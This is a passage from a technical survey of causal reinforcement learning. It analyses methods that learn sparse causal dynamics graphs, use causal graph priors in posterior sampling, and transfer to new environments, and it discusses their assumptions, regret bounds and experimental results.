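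The laboratory's log is itself confounded, so Liao and colleagues estimate P₁ with an instrument and bridge functions. They then collect all the models that fit both logs reasonably well and choose the policy with the highest worst-case return across these models. This keeps the agent from choosing actions that look good only because the logs contain few examples of them. For single-step decisions with simple linear models, the shortfall from the best policy shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of samples. Liao and colleagues report that numerical experiments support the method.

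The guarantee for many steps assumes a valid instrument, normally distributed transitions with known variance, and relevant functions that are linear in known features. Above all, we need to know which mechanisms differ between the environments. If the laboratory's cart had a stronger motor than the one at the new site, the formula would give a wrong answer, with no sign of the error in either log.

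## Dynamics models restricted to a sparse causal graph

RSC-SAC and DSAP both learn a sparse causal graph of the environment's dynamics, and both performed worse without the correct graph. Such a graph can help even when there are no hidden causes, because it limits the inputs the agent can use to predict each part of the next state.

### Factored transition models

A model-based agent learns to predict the next state from the present state and action, and uses these predictions to plan. In a factored MDP with state variables s₁, …, sₙ, the transition probability is a product with one factor for each variable:

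P(s′ | s, a) = P(s′₁ | PA₁) · P(s′₂ | PA₂) · … · P(s′ₙ | PAₙ).

The parents PAⱼ of s′ⱼ are a subset of the current state variables and the action. A dense model predicts every s′ⱼ from the whole state and the action.

Suppose an environment has ten binary state variables and one binary action. For each state variable, the model has a table that lists the probability that the variable equals 1 at the next step, given each combination of inputs. A dense table uses all 11 inputs, so it has 2¹¹ = 2,048 entries, and the ten tables together have 20,480. If each variable has at most three parents in the causal graph, each table has at most 2³ = 8 entries, and all ten have at most 80.

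Shorter tables need less data. If 100,000 recorded transitions cover all combinations evenly, each entry in a dense table has about 49 examples, while each entry in a table with three parents has 12,500. For a probability near 1/2, this reduces the typical error of the estimate from 0.07 to 0.004. The difference is greater for combinations that never occurred in training. If the tenth variable was always 0, half the entries in every dense table have no data, but tables that don't use that variable as an input are unaffected.

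A neural network gives a prediction for every input, but it has to extrapolate when the input is unlike its training data. *Causal Dynamics Learning for Task-Independent State Abstraction* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a robot in a room with two doors and a clock. A dense network may mispredict the angle of door A because door B is at a new angle or the clock shows a new time, although neither affects door A. Removing door B and the clock from door A's parents in the causal graph prevents this error. It does not help if door A itself is at an unfamiliar angle, or if its mechanism changes, for example because somebody oils its hinges.

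### Learning the graph

The bisimulation methods described earlier drop variables that don't matter to the reward, but they can still use a dense model for the variables they keep. Causal Dynamics Learning (CDL), the method of Wang and colleagues, looks for the parents of each variable separately:

1. Collect transitions by acting in the environment.
2. For each next-step variable s′ⱼ, learn to predict it from the action and all present variables, and also from the same inputs without one candidate parent sᵢ.
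3. On held-out data, estimate how much the candidate improves the prediction.
4. Draw an arrow from sᵢ to s′ⱼ if the improvement reaches a threshold ε.
5. Use the finished graph to decide which variables the agent needs for planning.

The measure in step 3 is the conditional mutual information,

CMIᵢⱼ = E[ log p(s′ⱼ | s, a) − log p(s′ⱼ | s without sᵢ, a) ].

Suppose that sᵢ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, whatever the other variables are, and that s′ⱼ copies it 90% of the time. With sᵢ as an input, the model gives the actual outcome a probability of 0.9 in 90% of cases and 0.1 in the rest, while without it the probability is always 0.5. The CMI is 0.9 · ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.37, far above the thresholds of 0.01 and 0.02 that Wang and colleagues used in some of their environments. If sᵢ had no effect, the CMI would be zero.

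One such test per pair is enough because they assume that the agent observes the full state, the process is Markov, causes come one step before their effects, and each variable influences its own next value. They also assume that the next values of different variables are independent given the present state and action. If sᵢ still helps to predict s′ⱼ when everything else in the present is known, then sᵢ must influence s′ⱼ directly. A hidden common cause of the two would make earlier states informative about the next state even when the present one is known, which the Markov assumption rules out. Finding every true arrow also requires faithfulness, the assumption that influences never cancel out so exactly that they leave no statistical trace.

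With 20 state variables and an action, CDL needs 420 tests, whereas applying ICP repeatedly may need millions. CDL can also work with data from a single environment, because it relies on time order and full observation to identify causes, while ICP relies on differences between environments. As a result, CDL never checks whether a mechanism stays the same in other environments.

Training a separate network for every test would take a lot of computation, so CDL uses one network for each next-step variable. The network turns each input into a list of features and takes the largest value of each feature across all inputs. To leave out an input, CDL sets its features to minus infinity, so they are never the largest. The same network can predict from all inputs, from all but one, or from the inferred parents alone, and training covers all three cases.

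Finally, CDL sorts the state variables into three groups. Controllable variables are descendants of the action, such as the angles of the doors. Action-relevant variables are not controllable but influence those that are, such as an obstacle that can block a door. The agent ignores the remaining variables, such as the clock. This abstraction does not depend on the task, unlike one based on the reward's ancestors, so an agent that has learnt to open door A already has the variables it needs for door B. But it fails if the task is to open a door at one o'clock, because the reward then depends on the clock.

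### Predictions in unfamiliar states

Wang and colleagues tested CDL in two simulated environments. The chemical environment resembles the Chemistry test for DSAP, in which colours spread along a hidden graph, but it has ten objects, and their positions vary slightly at random without affecting the colours. In the manipulation environment, a robot arm works with a movable block, a fixed block and a block that moves at random, while three markers drift without touching anything.

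Wang and colleagues created unfamiliar states by giving the objects or markers random new positions, then measured how accurately the models predicted the other variables. When the hidden graph was a collider, in which several objects influence one, CDL predicted 97.3% of colours correctly in both familiar and unfamiliar states. Neural Production Systems, a method that lets each variable depend on only one other at a time, fell from 88.0% to 35.7%. It chooses that variable based on the current state, so unfamiliar values can make it choose the wrong one. Its failure shows that restricting a model to a few inputs is not enough if they are the wrong ones. The accuracy of dense models fell by 60–90% in some of the more complex settings.

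These shifts were extreme. In the chemical environment, positions had a standard deviation of 0.01 in training and 1,000 in the main test. A densely connected graph neural network still did about as well as CDL on the collider at a test standard deviation of 100, and on the other two graphs at 10. In the manipulation environment, however, its predictions became much worse at a standard deviation of only 1. How much false parents harm a dense model's predictions therefore depends on the environment as well as the size of the shift.

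CDL also helped the agent learn new tasks. With CDL, the agent needed the least experience to learn to lift the movable block and stack it on the fixed one. The advantage was less clear in simpler tasks, such as reaching a position, where frequent rewards made learning easy with every method.

### Missing and false arrows

CDL recovered almost the whole graph in the chemical environment, with an accuracy of 99.1% even in the hardest version. Its accuracy of 90.2% in the manipulation environment overstates how much of the graph it recovered. 98% of the arrows it drew were correct, but it found only 61% of the true ones. These figures imply that about 135 of the 552 possible arrows are true, so an empty graph would already have an accuracy of about 76%.

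Most of the missing arrows ran from the fixed and randomly moving blocks to the arm. These blocks can stop the arm, but the arm seldom touches them. In the copying example, suppose that sᵢ influences s′ⱼ in only 1% of transitions, and that the other variables reveal which ones. The CMI falls from 0.37 to 0.0037, below both thresholds, even though the influence is strong whenever it occurs. Without the arrow from a block to the arm, the agent may plan to push straight through the block.

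Better exploration can make rare influences more frequent in the data. CDL rewards its exploring agent for transitions that the dense model predicts better than the current causal model, since these suggest a missing arrow. The resulting graphs were 90.2% accurate, compared with 89.1% when the robot chose its skills at random. Accuracy was 88.9% with an agent that sought out any transition the causal model predicted badly. That agent kept moving the movable block, whose motion was hard to predict, and neglected the others. One percentage point is five or six arrows, so the improvement was small, and most of the missing arrows were still not found.

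A lower threshold would recover some of them but also let in false ones. Wang and colleagues chose the threshold for each run by searching for the best F1 score, which combines the share of true arrows found with the share of drawn arrows that are true. Computing this score requires the true graph, which somebody using CDL in a new environment would not have. The reported accuracies are therefore optimistic, much as IRM's results were when experimenters used the test domain to choose its settings. (A Bayesian agent can avoid committing to one graph by giving several graphs a probability.)

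An alternative to a threshold is to penalise the number of arrows during training. In the manipulation environment, this method found only 46% of the true arrows, and 16% of the arrows it drew were false. Under the penalty, the model keeps an arrow only if it improves average accuracy enough. It kept arrows for chance correlations with the constantly moving markers but left out arrows for real but rare collisions.

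A false arrow makes predictions worse when the irrelevant variable takes an unfamiliar value. In one of CDL's three runs in the manipulation environment, a false arrow from a marker made predictions slightly worse when the markers moved to new positions. A missing arrow causes errors in familiar states too, because the model lacks an input required for the prediction.

Redundant variables can also hide true arrows. If the state contains both the angles of a robot's joints and the position of its hand, neither adds anything once we know the other, so both arrows disappear. ICP similarly returned no cause when temperature was recorded in both Celsius and Fahrenheit. Wang and colleagues assume that the state has no such redundancy.

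Restricting a model to the true causal graph also brings no benefit if that graph is dense. In one test environment, five objects of different weights push one another around a small grid. Heavy objects push light ones, but a light object at the edge can also block a heavy one, so every object can affect every other. CDL learnt this graph perfectly and, as expected, did no better than a dense model.

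### Adding the reward to the graph

CDL keeps every variable the agent can control, even if the task involves only one. It can also omit variables that matter, such as a traffic light, which the driver cannot change but must obey. *Building Minimal and Reusable Causal State Abstractions for Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang et al., 2024) corrects both faults with Causal Bisimulation Modeling (CBM).

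CBM learns to predict the reward with and without each variable and applies the same kind of threshold as CDL to find the reward's parents. It then follows the arrows of the dynamics graph backwards to find their ancestors. The resulting set of variables gives a bisimulation, by the theorem on reward ancestors. The agent learns a new reward model for each task but can reuse the dynamics model.

CBM also uses an implicit dynamics model, which scores each possible next value and chooses the one with the highest score, instead of calculating the next value directly. During training, the model learns to score the true next value above randomly chosen alternatives. Wang and colleagues prefer implicit models because physical contact creates sudden changes. For example, a block stays still until the gripper touches it, and an ordinary network tends to smooth over that jump.

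However, the CMI is hard to estimate with such a model when a variable is almost deterministic, such as the position of an untouched block. The scores peak sharply at the right position, and the random alternatives nearly always miss that peak. The estimate weights these alternatives by how plausible they are, but the weights must add up to 1, so even very implausible alternatives receive large weights if no better ones are available. The estimated CMI is then too high, and CBM adds a false arrow to the graph. Wang and colleagues reduced this error by penalising large scores and steep slopes, which flattens the peak.

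They compared implicit and ordinary models in two robot environments. One has blocks, and in the other the robot uses an L-shaped tool to pull a distant block within reach. The last three columns show how many variables each method correctly kept or dropped, judged against the true parents of the reward.

| Dynamics model | Block graph | Tool graph | Variables for picking | Variables for stacking | Variables for tool task |
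|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 87.5% | 82.6% | 53.2% | 59.6% | 80.0% |
| Implicit | 90.5% | 85.5% | 95.7% | 95.7% | 98.8% |

Improving the graph's accuracy by three points raised the accuracy of the variable selection by 19 to 43 points. A single false arrow into an ancestor of the reward can make this much difference, because it adds a variable and all of that variable's ancestors to the selection. A graph can therefore be accurate on average and still give a poor state description.

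Wang and colleagues then replaced every task-irrelevant variable with random noise. Policies that used CBM's selection kept about the same success rate at picking and stacking, but those that used CDL's selection did not. All these policies learnt by trial and error from the variables they received, so a sparse dynamics model could not stop them from relying on an irrelevant variable. Preventing this requires removing the variable from the policy's inputs.

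### Influences that come and go

Pitis, Creager and Garg (2020) object in *Counterfactual Data Augmentation using Locally Factored Dynamics* that most realistic causal graphs are nearly dense. A graph needs an arrow from one variable to another if the first can directly influence the second, however rarely. In billiards, any ball may hit any other, so every ball has an arrow to every other ball, even though few of them are touching at most moments. Pitis et al. propose using a local causal graph, which contains only the influences possible in some region of the state space. Two balls are independent in the local graph for a region where they are far apart.

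The CoDA method uses this independence to create new training data. Suppose that two recorded transitions each contain a red and a blue ball that do not interact. CoDA combines the red ball's present and next positions from one transition with the blue ball's from the other. If the balls would interact in the combined state, CoDA discards the combination. Otherwise, it has a new transition that obeys the laws of motion, without predicting anything. In principle, 1,000 recorded transitions with three independent parts each provide 1,000³, or a billion, combinations.

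This check makes swapping safer than in RSC-SAC if the mechanisms are the same in both recordings. Pitis and colleagues give the example of two rooms, one of them icy. The floor never changes within either room, so movement there seems independent of it. But combining movement on ice with the dry room's floor gives a physically wrong result. Swapping data between environments with different dynamics is therefore risky unless the agent knows what differs.

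Pitis and colleagues trained agents to play a version of the video game Pong from fixed sets of recorded transitions. With 25,000 real transitions, average success was 13.2. Adding an equal number of artificial transitions raised it to 18.5 when they came from an ensemble of seven dynamics models, and to 43.8 when they came from CoDA. With 250,000 real transitions, average success was 78.2 on real data alone, 77.9 with the ensemble and 85.0 with CoDA. Adding CoDA's transitions helped roughly as much as doubling the real data.

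In another task, with colliding objects, Pitis and colleagues found that the same network helped when it only indicated which objects interact, but the agent did badly when the network generated the new transitions. So a network can be accurate enough to identify which objects interact without being able to predict where they go. CoDA did better still when it received the true interactions, and a network that misses an interaction can produce impossible data. These experiments mainly measured how much data the agent needs rather than how it copes with a changed environment. *MoCoDA* (2022) generalises the method: the designer chooses which combinations of parent values to create, and a locally factored dynamics model predicts their outcomes.

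Local graphs can also improve predictions in unfamiliar states. *Fine-Grained Causal Dynamics Learning with Quantization for Improving Robustness in Reinforcement Learning* (Hwang, Kwak and colleagues, 2024) introduces FCDL, a method that sorts situations into groups and learns a graph for each group. FCDL encodes the state and action as a vector and finds the nearest of 16 learnt reference points, each of which has its own graph. The dynamics model then predicts each variable only from its parents in that graph. Training adjusts the reference points, graphs and predictions together, with a penalty on the number of arrows.

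In one experiment, every node in a chemical environment normally depends on all the nodes before it, but when the first node is red, the others depend only on it. The agent trained in both situations. During testing, the first node was always red, and the agent received noisy readings of two, four or six nodes that no longer mattered. In the other experiment, a robot arm had to reach a moving ball. A box attracts the ball only if both are magnetic. During testing, they were never both magnetic, but the box was in an unfamiliar place. The table gives average rewards over eight runs.

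| Model | Chemical, training | 2 noisy nodes | 4 noisy nodes | 6 noisy nodes | Magnetic, training | Magnetic, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense network | 19.00 | 6.49 | 5.93 | 6.84 | 8.37 | 0.86 |
| CDL | 18.95 | 9.37 | 8.23 | 9.50 | 8.75 | 1.10 |
| True global graph | 19.64 | 7.83 | 8.04 | 9.66 | 8.42 | 0.95 |
| Separate graph for each sample | 19.30 | 10.95 | 9.11 | 10.32 | 8.48 | 1.31 |
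| FCDL | 19.28 | 15.27 | 14.73 | 13.62 | 8.52 | 4.81 |

The model with the true global graph did no better than CDL, and both failed badly in the tests. The edges in both graphs are correct, since the box can influence the ball. But both models still take the box's position as an input when the box has no influence, so an unfamiliar position makes the prediction worse. A graph of a variable's true causes is therefore not enough if the model cannot detect when those causes are inactive.

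Inferring a separate graph for each sample helped little, although in principle it should solve this problem. Hwang and colleagues found that this approach inferred different graphs for familiar and unfamiliar states even when the same influences were active. FCDL assigned most of the unfamiliar states to the right group. Its reward in the magnetic test still varied widely, with a mean of 4.81 and a standard deviation of 3.01, and the mean was little more than half its reward in training. Using anywhere from 4 to 32 groups made little difference, but training was often unstable with only two.

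### Which ingredient helps

Most of these methods differ from their competitors in several ways at once. In *Outcome-Aware Agents*, Madapathi (2026) tries to measure the effect of each component separately in a model called AC-LSCM (Action-Conditioned Latent Structural Causal Model). The study is a single-author preprint from October 2026 that withdraws its first version's main claim, that the model reduced safety violations 36-fold compared with a Transformer.

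Madapathi found that the original model had learnt an empty graph in every run. On the ten-variable graph it missed all eight true arrows, and this error count of eight was reported in the first version as a sign of accuracy. The safety test was also flawed because its dangerous actions used values outside the training range. When the new study moved all values inside that range, the Transformer's violation rate fell from 15.6% to 2.0%.

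The new study uses seven random causal graphs, five with 10 variables and two with 20. Each variable's next value is a smooth function of its parents plus noise, and an action sets one variable to a chosen value. AC-LSCM has a small network for each variable, a learnt sparse graph that determines each network's inputs, and a rule that an action replaces the mechanism of the variable it sets. The study compares it with three models that have no graph: a simple network with a learnt latent state (the VAE), a recurrent network and a small Transformer.

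Each model was used with the same planner, which simulates six possible actions for three steps, rejects those that would push a safety variable over its limit, and picks the most useful of the rest. If none seems safe, it does nothing. Madapathi rescales the rate of safety violations so that 0 matches a planner given the true mechanisms and 1 matches a planner that predicts no change. On one graph, these planners had violation rates of 3.7% and 37.7%, so AC-LSCM's rate of 7.6% becomes (7.6 − 3.7)/(37.7 − 3.7) ≈ 0.11.

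The table shows these normalised excess violations. Training included only actions that set one variable, so actions that set two variables test new combinations. The first three rows use the observed variables as the model's factors, while the last row uses factors the model learns.

| Model | 10 variables, one set | 10 variables, two set | 20 variables, one set | 20 variables, two set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
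| AC-LSCM | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| AC-LSCM without sparsity | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.44 | 0.53 |
| AC-LSCM with the true graph | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.34 | 0.36 |
| Best competitor | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| AC-LSCM with learnt factors | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.90 | 0.95 |

Over 408 training runs, AC-LSCM with observed factors had a lower three-step prediction error than its competitors in all 396 paired comparisons. The comparisons are not independent, because they come from only 33 combinations of graph, random seed and amount of data, each used to compare the model with six versions of the competitors on two kinds of action. Even so, this consistency is strong evidence that the model predicts better in systems of this type.

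The evidence on safety is weaker. With 10 variables and familiar actions, AC-LSCM was safer than the best competitor in only 8 of 15 paired comparisons. With 20 variables, the difference was larger but still less than its standard error, and AC-LSCM was safer in only four of six comparisons. The clearest result is for unfamiliar pairs of actions (0.18 against 0.28), where AC-LSCM was safer in 13 of 15 comparisons. Separate mechanisms should also help most here, because the model can combine the effects of two actions it has only seen apart.

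Much of the benefit came from handling actions correctly. Madapathi gave the competitors a wrapper that predicts the next state without any action and then overwrites the variables that the action sets. With 10 variables and familiar actions, the recurrent network improved from 0.49 to 0.38 and the Transformer from 0.45 to 0.36. The best competitors in the table all use this wrapper, which requires only that the designer know which variables each action sets. Building the rule into AC-LSCM made little difference. A version that had to learn the effect of its actions scored 0.26 instead of 0.25.

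Sparsity seems to account for most of AC-LSCM's remaining lead in safety. Without it, the model scored almost the same as the best competitor in three of the four columns. AC-LSCM recovered the 10-variable graphs exactly in all 15 runs and missed only two to four of the 56 or 66 arrows in the larger ones. With only 500 training steps, the sparsity penalty had not yet removed any arrows, but the model still predicted better than its competitors, so its advantage in that case must come from the separate mechanisms and the handling of actions.

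Madapathi also trained models on counterfactual pairs, which show what would have happened if the action had been different but the noise had been the same. These pairs lowered AC-LSCM's violations from 0.41 to 0.33 with 20 variables, but made no difference with 10 and gave the competing methods no clear benefit. Even with the true graph, a quarter to a third of the gap to the ideal planner remained in most tests, so much of the remaining error must come from learning the mechanisms from noisy data.

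The choice of factors mattered more than any of these ingredients. When AC-LSCM learnt its own factors, it did worse than every competitor. An action on the third observed variable set the third learnt factor, but nothing in training made that factor correspond to that variable. The wrapper, which acts on the observed variables, halved the violations from 0.68 to 0.34. Removing the sparsity penalty lowered them almost as much, to 0.35, so a sparse graph over the wrong variables was worse than a dense one. Adding counterfactual pairs to this dense version cut them to 0.20, the best result of any model for familiar actions with 10 variables. Learnt factors can therefore work, though data alone may not identify the right ones. In practice, only a simulator can supply counterfactual pairs.

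The systems in this study suit AC-LSCM unusually well because they have the same form as the model and their variables can be observed directly, with only a little noise. Their mechanisms also stay the same between training and testing, so the study tests the model on new actions in a familiar system but not on changed mechanisms.

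## A causal graph as the prior in Bayesian reinforcement learning

A Bayesian agent can assign probabilities to many causal graphs and revise these probabilities as data arrive, whereas CDL uses a threshold to settle on one graph. A designer who already knows some of the causes can build that knowledge into the prior probabilities.

### Posterior sampling

Posterior sampling, also known as Thompson sampling, is a simple way to act on such a belief. The agent starts with a prior over environments and repeats four steps in every episode:

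1. Draw one environment at random from the current belief.
2. Compute the best policy for that environment, as if it were certainly the true one.
3. Follow this policy in the real environment for one episode.
4. Update the belief by Bayes' rule, using what happened.

The random draw makes the agent explore. If a cart agent assigns a probability of 0.3 to a rough rail and 0.7 to a smooth one, it plans for a rough rail in about three episodes out of ten. The distance the cart rolls then shows whether the rail is rough or smooth. Once the agent is nearly certain, almost every draw is the same and exploration stops.

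Researchers judge such an agent by its Bayesian regret. This is the total return it loses over K episodes compared with an agent that knew the environment from the start, averaged over environments drawn from the prior. If the regret grows in proportion to √K, the average loss per episode shrinks in proportion to 1/√K.

The prior is difficult to write down. A doctor would struggle to state a probability distribution over how each patient might respond to treatment, but can easily say that diabetes affects glucose levels. *Exploiting Causal Graph Priors with Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning* (Mutti, De Santi et al., 2023) therefore lets the designer supply a partial list of known causal arrows.

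### From a list of arrows to a belief over graphs

Their algorithm, C-PSRL, takes this list and a sparseness limit Z, the largest number of parents a variable may have. For each next-step variable, it enumerates every set of at most Z parents that includes the known ones. These sets start with equal probability, and each has its own prior over the entries of the transition table.

In every episode, C-PSRL draws a parent set for each variable and then draws the table entries. Together these define a complete factored MDP, for which it computes the best policy. After the episode, it uses the outcomes to update both levels of its belief, the one over parent sets and the one over table entries. Each parent set gains or loses probability according to how well it predicted the outcomes.

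If there are d inputs and η parents of a variable are known, the number of candidate parent sets for that variable is

C(d − η, 0) + C(d − η, 1) + … + C(d − η, Z − η),

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i items from n. With nine inputs and a limit of 5, known parents reduce the number quickly:

| Known parents | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate parent sets | 382 | 163 | 64 | 22 | 6 | 1 |

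Six variables with 64 candidate parent sets each give about 69 billion possible graphs, but the agent needs only 6 · 64 = 384 probabilities. It can choose each variable's parents separately because every arrow runs from the present step to the next, so no combination can form a cycle.

A small example shows how data can support one graph over another. Suppose a binary variable y has either no parents or one parent, a binary input x, and the agent places a uniform prior on each unknown probability that y = 1. The agent sees eight transitions, four with x = 1 and four with x = 0. If y equals x every time, the data are 25 times as likely with the arrow from x to y as without it. If y equals 1 in half the cases for each value of x, the data are only 1.4 times as likely without the arrow as with it. With 80 transitions in the same proportions, the ratio in favour of the arrow exceeds 10²¹ in the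 first case, while the ratio against it is still only 3.7 in the second.

The evidence is so lopsided because a graph that lacks a necessary arrow cannot represent the true probabilities, while a graph with an unnecessary arrow still can. Its table entries for x = 0 and x = 1 just have to be equal.

Mutti and colleagues prove that, after enough episodes, a graph picked at random from those the agent has sampled contains all the true arrows with high probability, though it may also contain extra ones. The result assumes that leaving out any true arrow would lower the best achievable return by more than ε. Extra arrows matter little while the agent stays in the same environment, but they can do harm in a new one, as one of CDL's false arrows did.

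### Reading the regret bound

The main theorem bounds the Bayesian regret of C-PSRL over K episodes, up to constants and logarithmic factors, by

( H^(5/2) · N^(1+Z/2) · d_Y + √(H · 2^(d_X − η)) ) · √K.

H is the number of steps in an episode, N the number of values each variable can take, d_Y the number of state variables and d_X the number of inputs. η is the smallest number of known parents that any variable has. If a doctor lists ten causes of blood pressure but none of glucose, η is 0 and the ten listed causes do not improve the bound.

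The first term comes from learning the transition tables once the graph is known. It grows with the number of parents because the table for a variable with Z parents has N^Z rows. The second term comes from finding the graph, and 2^(d_X − η) is a simple upper limit on the number of candidate parent sets. Each additional known parent per variable divides the second term by √2 but leaves the first unchanged, because the tables stay the same length.

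In the main experiment, H = 100, N = 2, Z = 5, d_Y = 6, d_X = 9 and η = 2. The first term is then about 6.8 million and the second about 113. Hidden constants make this comparison rough, but the first term is so much larger that known arrows should barely affect the regret. Mutti and colleagues found this when they varied the number of known parents from one to four over 20 runs. They give the same explanation and expect prior knowledge to matter more in larger problems.

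The bound is also far too loose to predict the regret in a problem of this size. After 500 episodes it is about 150 million, but even an agent that earned no reward would have a regret of at most 50,000. The corresponding bound for ordinary posterior sampling, H√(SAK) for S states and A actions, is about 3,000 times smaller here, yet C-PSRL did better in the experiment. If the problem is scaled up in the same proportions, the C-PSRL bound becomes the smaller of the two at around 37 inputs. The theorem is therefore more useful for describing how regret grows in large problems.

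### Learning speed in one environment

The main experiment used randomly generated factored MDPs with the sizes above. C-PSRL had much lower regret than ordinary posterior sampling and came close to a version that was given the whole graph. Mutti and colleagues drew these environments from the agent's own prior, so the prior was correct by construction.

The second experiment used Taxi, a standard test in which a driver picks up a passenger on a grid and takes them to a destination. On a 3 × 3 grid, both methods eventually found a good policy. On a 5 × 5 grid, C-PSRL found one, while the regret of ordinary posterior sampling was still growing linearly after 400 episodes.

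Ordinary posterior sampling learns a separate distribution for every combination of state and action, so C-PSRL had the advantage of both a sparse factored model and the list of known arrows. The experiments did not include C-PSRL with an empty list. Since the number of known arrows made little difference in the random environments, most of the gain there probably came from sparse factoring.

Both experiments measured how fast an agent learns within one environment, so the results are not evidence about how it would perform when deployed in a different one. C-PSRL assumes that no hidden common causes affect the transitions. It also needs an exact solution to each factored MDP it samples, which is intractable to compute in general.

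### A graph shared by a family of environments

An earlier paper by the same group deals with transfer directly. Mutti, De Santi and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Efficient Causal Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Systematic Generalization*, consider a large, possibly infinite, family of environments with the same states and actions but different transition probabilities. The agent can experiment in M of them. It then receives a reward function and has to plan for any other member of the family without first acting there. Their method has five steps:

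1. In each training environment, set the state and action to random values many times and record what follows.
2. Test every input against every next-step variable, and draw an arrow wherever the two are dependent.
3. Keep only the arrows found in all M environments.
4. Pool the data and estimate each variable's transition table given its shared parents.
5. For a new environment and reward function, compute the best policy for the pooled tables.

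In their example, each environment is a person, and the agent advises on sleep, study, exercise, diet and caffeine. Diet affects everybody's weight, but caffeine affects only some people's, so the third step should remove the arrow from caffeine to weight. Mutti and colleagues call only the shared arrows "causal", but in an SCM of one person whose weight is affected by caffeine, that arrow would be causal too.

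The theorem states that, with high probability, the policy's return falls short of the best possible by less than ε + ε_λ. More data can make ε as small as one likes. The number of samples needed grows in proportion to

M · H⁶ · d_S³ · Z² · n^(5Z+3) / ε²,

again ignoring logarithmic factors, where d_S is the number of state variables and n the number of values each can take. The size of the family does not appear, only the number of training environments, which is the main attraction of the result.

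The other part, ε_λ = 2λH³ · d_S · n^(2Z+1), remains however much data the agent collects in training. Here λ is the largest sum of absolute differences between the pooled model's next-state probabilities and the true ones in any member of the family. It measures how much of the dynamics the environments do not share.

These quantities are very large even in a small problem. With two binary state variables, one binary action, two parents per variable, ten steps, three training environments and ε = 1, the formula gives about 800 billion samples, ignoring constants, although the state and action have only eight possible combinations. With λ = 0.01, ε_λ is 1,280, while the highest possible return is 10.

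The size of ε_λ comes mostly from the method of proof. An error of λ in the probabilities at one step changes the expected return by at most λ times the maximum remaining return. Summing this bound over all steps, once for the best policy and once for the chosen one, gives λH(H − 1), or 0.9 in this example. Some error is unavoidable when the new environment has dynamics the agent has never seen, but it can be much smaller than the theorem's bound.

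### Sharing a graph is not sharing its probabilities

Mutti and colleagues motivate their approach with physics, where gravity differs from planet to planet but the causal structure of motion is the same everywhere. Their theorem requires more than a shared causal structure, because the agent plans with the pooled probabilities as well as the graph's arrows. Suppose a push brings the cart to the mark with probability 0.9 in a room with a smooth rail and 0.4 in a room with a rough one. The graph is the same in both rooms, but the pooled probability is 0.65, so λ is at least 0.5 and the guarantee is useless.

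A shared graph could still help an agent that learns in the new environment. The 2023 paper proposes using the arrows that hold for all previous patients as the prior for the next patient, but its experiments do not test this.

The theorem also assumes that every arrow common to the training environments is common to the whole family. Suppose caffeine affects the weight of half of all people. With three people in training, there is a 1/8 chance that all three have this link, in which case the method would wrongly treat it as universal. With five such independent links, the chance of at least one such mistake would be 49%. The theorem further assumes that effects specific to single environments average out over the training set.

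Testing inputs one at a time can also miss true arrows. For example, if a cart's motor has a reversing switch, the cart's direction depends on both the push and the switch's position. When both are set at random, neither alone predicts which way the cart moves, so the tests find neither arrow. C-PSRL can find both because it compares whole sets of parents.

When trained on three simulated people, the method recovered their shared causal graph once it had enough data, and it planned well for a new person. The error in the pooled probabilities levelled off at about 0.05 because the individual effects did not quite average out. The simulated people were built to share a causal structure, so the simulation tests the theory under favourable conditions.

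### Not knowing which environment one is in

*Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues, 2021) treats generalisation as a problem of uncertainty and uses no causal graph. Its example is a robot that has to find the otters in a zoo. The robot can look through the windows of each enclosure, which works 95% of the time, or read a hand-drawn map that shows where the otters are. In the training zoos, it can learn to read every map perfectly, so the map is the better strategy. But in new zoos, looking through the windows is better if the robot misreads more than 5% of the maps.

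The map contains all the information the robot needs, so the task is fully observed. But the robot has seen too few maps to know how to interpret a new one, so the otters' location is effectively hidden from it. Ghosh and colleagues call this an epistemic POMDP, a partially observable decision process created by the agent's lack of knowledge. At the start of each episode, the process draws an environment from the agent's belief after training. The agent sees the state but not which environment it is in.

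If the true environment is drawn from the prior, a policy's expected return at test time equals its expected return in the epistemic POMDP. The best policy for the epistemic POMDP therefore also generalises best. This policy often needs memory, because events early in an episode provide information about the environment.

Posterior sampling uses the same kind of belief but can do badly in a single test episode. In another example from Ghosh and colleagues, the agent guesses the label of an image and loses 1 for every wrong guess until it gets the label right. Suppose that it believes a new image has label A, B or C with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and that the discount factor is 0.9. Its expected return depends heavily on how it uses this belief:

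| Strategy | Expected return |
|---|---|
| Guess A every time | −5.0 |
| Draw one label and keep to it for the episode (posterior sampling) | −6.2 |
| Draw a new label for every guess | −1.6 |
| Guess A, then B, then C | −0.7 |

Posterior sampling would correct its mistake in the next episode, but an agent facing a single test doesn't get another one. In the zoo, an agent using posterior sampling would never look through the windows, because every environment it could sample has a definite way to read the map, and following the map is the best policy in each of them.

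Computing the exact belief is too hard for games with images, so Ghosh and colleagues approximate it with an algorithm called LEEP. It trains four policies, each on a different random resample of the training levels. A penalty keeps them close to a combined policy, which gives weight to any action that at least one of the four favours. Ghosh and colleagues tested LEEP with 200 training levels on four Procgen games, chosen because earlier work had found a large generalisation gap in them. It beat PPO, a standard RL algorithm, on Maze, Heist and Dodgeball and matched it on BigFish. When trained on only 50 levels of Maze, PPO became worse on new levels than the random policy it started from, while LEEP avoided this decline.

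An ensemble without the penalty also beat PPO but did worse than LEEP, so some of the benefit came from having several policies and some from making them agree. An agent can therefore improve its generalisation without any causal assumption, at least when the test levels come from the same distribution as the training levels, as they do in Procgen.

The two approaches answer different questions and could work together. The epistemic POMDP defines the best behaviour given a belief, and a causal graph can help to define the belief. In the two training rooms, red walls always came with rough rails. Resampling those rooms, as LEEP does, never produces a red wall with a smooth rail. A prior that treats paint and friction as separate mechanisms can give this combination some probability, and the best policy may then begin with a trial push. (For many purposes, a belief over a few quantities that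 describe what changed would be enough.)

### When the prior is wrong

All these guarantees assume that the prior is correct, or at least gives the truth some probability. C-PSRL's prior gives zero probability to every graph that lacks a listed arrow or has a variable with more than Z parents. Listing an arrow that isn't in the true graph has different consequences from setting Z too low.

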